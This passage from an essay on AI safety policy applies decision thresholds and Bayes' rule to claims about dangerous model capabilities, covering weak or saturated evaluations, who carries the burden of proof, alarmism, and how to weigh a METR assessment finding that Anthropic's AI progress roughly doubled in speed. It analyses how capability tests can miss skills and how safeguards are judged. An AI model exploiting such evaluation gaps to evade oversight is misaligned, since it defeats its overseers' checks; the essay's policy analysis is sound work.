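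The strict rule suits the firm well. A vague claim will seldom make a careful buyer 90% sure, so ignoring such claims will rarely change the firm's decision. The rule would suit the safety team badly, because weak evidence can easily move a probability from 5% to 15%, which is enough to change what the team should do.

### Dangerous abilities and the burden of proof

The same arithmetic applies to claims that a model cannot do something dangerous. Acting on such a claim means releasing the model without a safeguard. If wrongly accepting the claim would do nine times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, the team needs to be more than 90% sure that the model lacks the ability, which is equivalent to the 10% threshold for claims that it can.

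When nobody has run a good test, the strict rule rejects both "the model can do this" and "the model cannot". Someone must still decide whether to release the model, and the rule provides no way to do so. The effect of missing evidence then depends on who carries the burden of proof. It favours release if companies may release a model unless somebody proves it dangerous, and waiting if they must first show that it is safe enough.

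When a model fails a test for a dangerous skill, the failure is evidence of safety only if the test would probably have revealed the skill. Suppose a team thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has the skill, and that a model without it never passes the test. If a model with the skill would pass 90% of the time, a failure lowers the team's estimate to about 4%, and the team can release the model. If a model with the skill would pass only 20% of the time, perhaps because the testers used a poor scaffold, a failure lowers the estimate only to about 26%. Without a test, the estimate stays at 30%. A company that says it "found no evidence" of the skill could be in any of these three situations.

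Saturation makes the problem worse, because a developer can't use a test to rule out an ability once its models pass that test. Anthropic had reached that point when it turned to a staff survey. Passing the test doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, since the test was probably easier than the real activity. But the company has lost its best evidence that the model lacks the ability, and a team with a 10% threshold should keep its safeguards until it has something better.

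There are good reasons to place this burden on the developer. It has the money, the logs and the model, often months before anyone else can use the model, and it profits from the release. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. OpenAI itself argues that governments should require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI development.

Developers must be able to meet the burden of proof. Nobody can show that no prompt, scaffold or budget would ever produce a success. Even 3,000 failed attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to 0.1%, and at that rate an attacker who could make 3,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A regulator should therefore specify which attackers it is concerned about and what resources they have, and accept either evidence that they would fail or safeguards that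 would stop them. An unlimited demand for proof would block every release, including models that help people find and fix security flaws, and the regulator should count those losses too.

### Whether anyone could raise an alarm

One objection to a 10% threshold is that it gives power to alarmists. Anyone can claim that AI is about to cause a catastrophe, and a standard this lenient seems to oblige everyone else to respond.

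An announcement can still be weak evidence even when the threshold is low. Suppose a safety team initially gives a danger a 1% chance of being real. By Bayes' rule, a report would raise that to 10% only if it were 11 times as likely to appear if the danger were real as if it weren't. Someone who warns about every new model would probably make the report in either case, so it should barely change the team's estimate.

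The threshold also depends on what the person raising the alarm wants done. If looking into a report costs $10,000 and ignoring a true one would cost $990,000, looking into it is worthwhile when the probability that it is true is above about 1%. Stopping the development of a new model for a year costs far more, so it requires much stronger evidence. Most alarms should lead first to a request for logs or to a test.

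The objection is right that a team that acts at just above 10% will be wrong almost nine times out of ten in such cases, and that people who have sat through several false alarms may ignore a true one. That lost trust is part of the harm of false acceptance. The objection is also right that the formula gives alarmists a reason to exaggerate. If missing a danger would be 999 times as harmful as a needless precaution, the threshold falls to 0.1%, so a speaker could win the argument by describing a bigger disaster. The size of the harm is also a factual claim, and whoever makes it should have to explain how the model's ability would lead to that much damage.

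Some of the alarms raised in November 2026 were better supported than others. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, who saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster killing very large numbers of people within six months. His statement, as quoted, includes no metric, method or definite probability. The most influential new evidence was the finding in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster.

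METR's finding would fail a strict reading of the rule, because readers can't check much of the method. It still deserves far more weight than an unsupported warning. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and METR listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also discounted figures that would have made the story more dramatic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees in informal polls estimated the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, and that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. But METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for its access, and critics quoted by Mother Jones doubt that it can act as a check on the company.

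A finding like that is strong enough to justify modest steps, such as having Anthropic show the redacted evidence to a government reviewer who doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. It isn't enough to support Christiano's six-month warning, because a doubling in the speed of progress on well-defined tasks doesn't show that any model is close to being able to kill large numbers of people. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is among the most worried, said that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".
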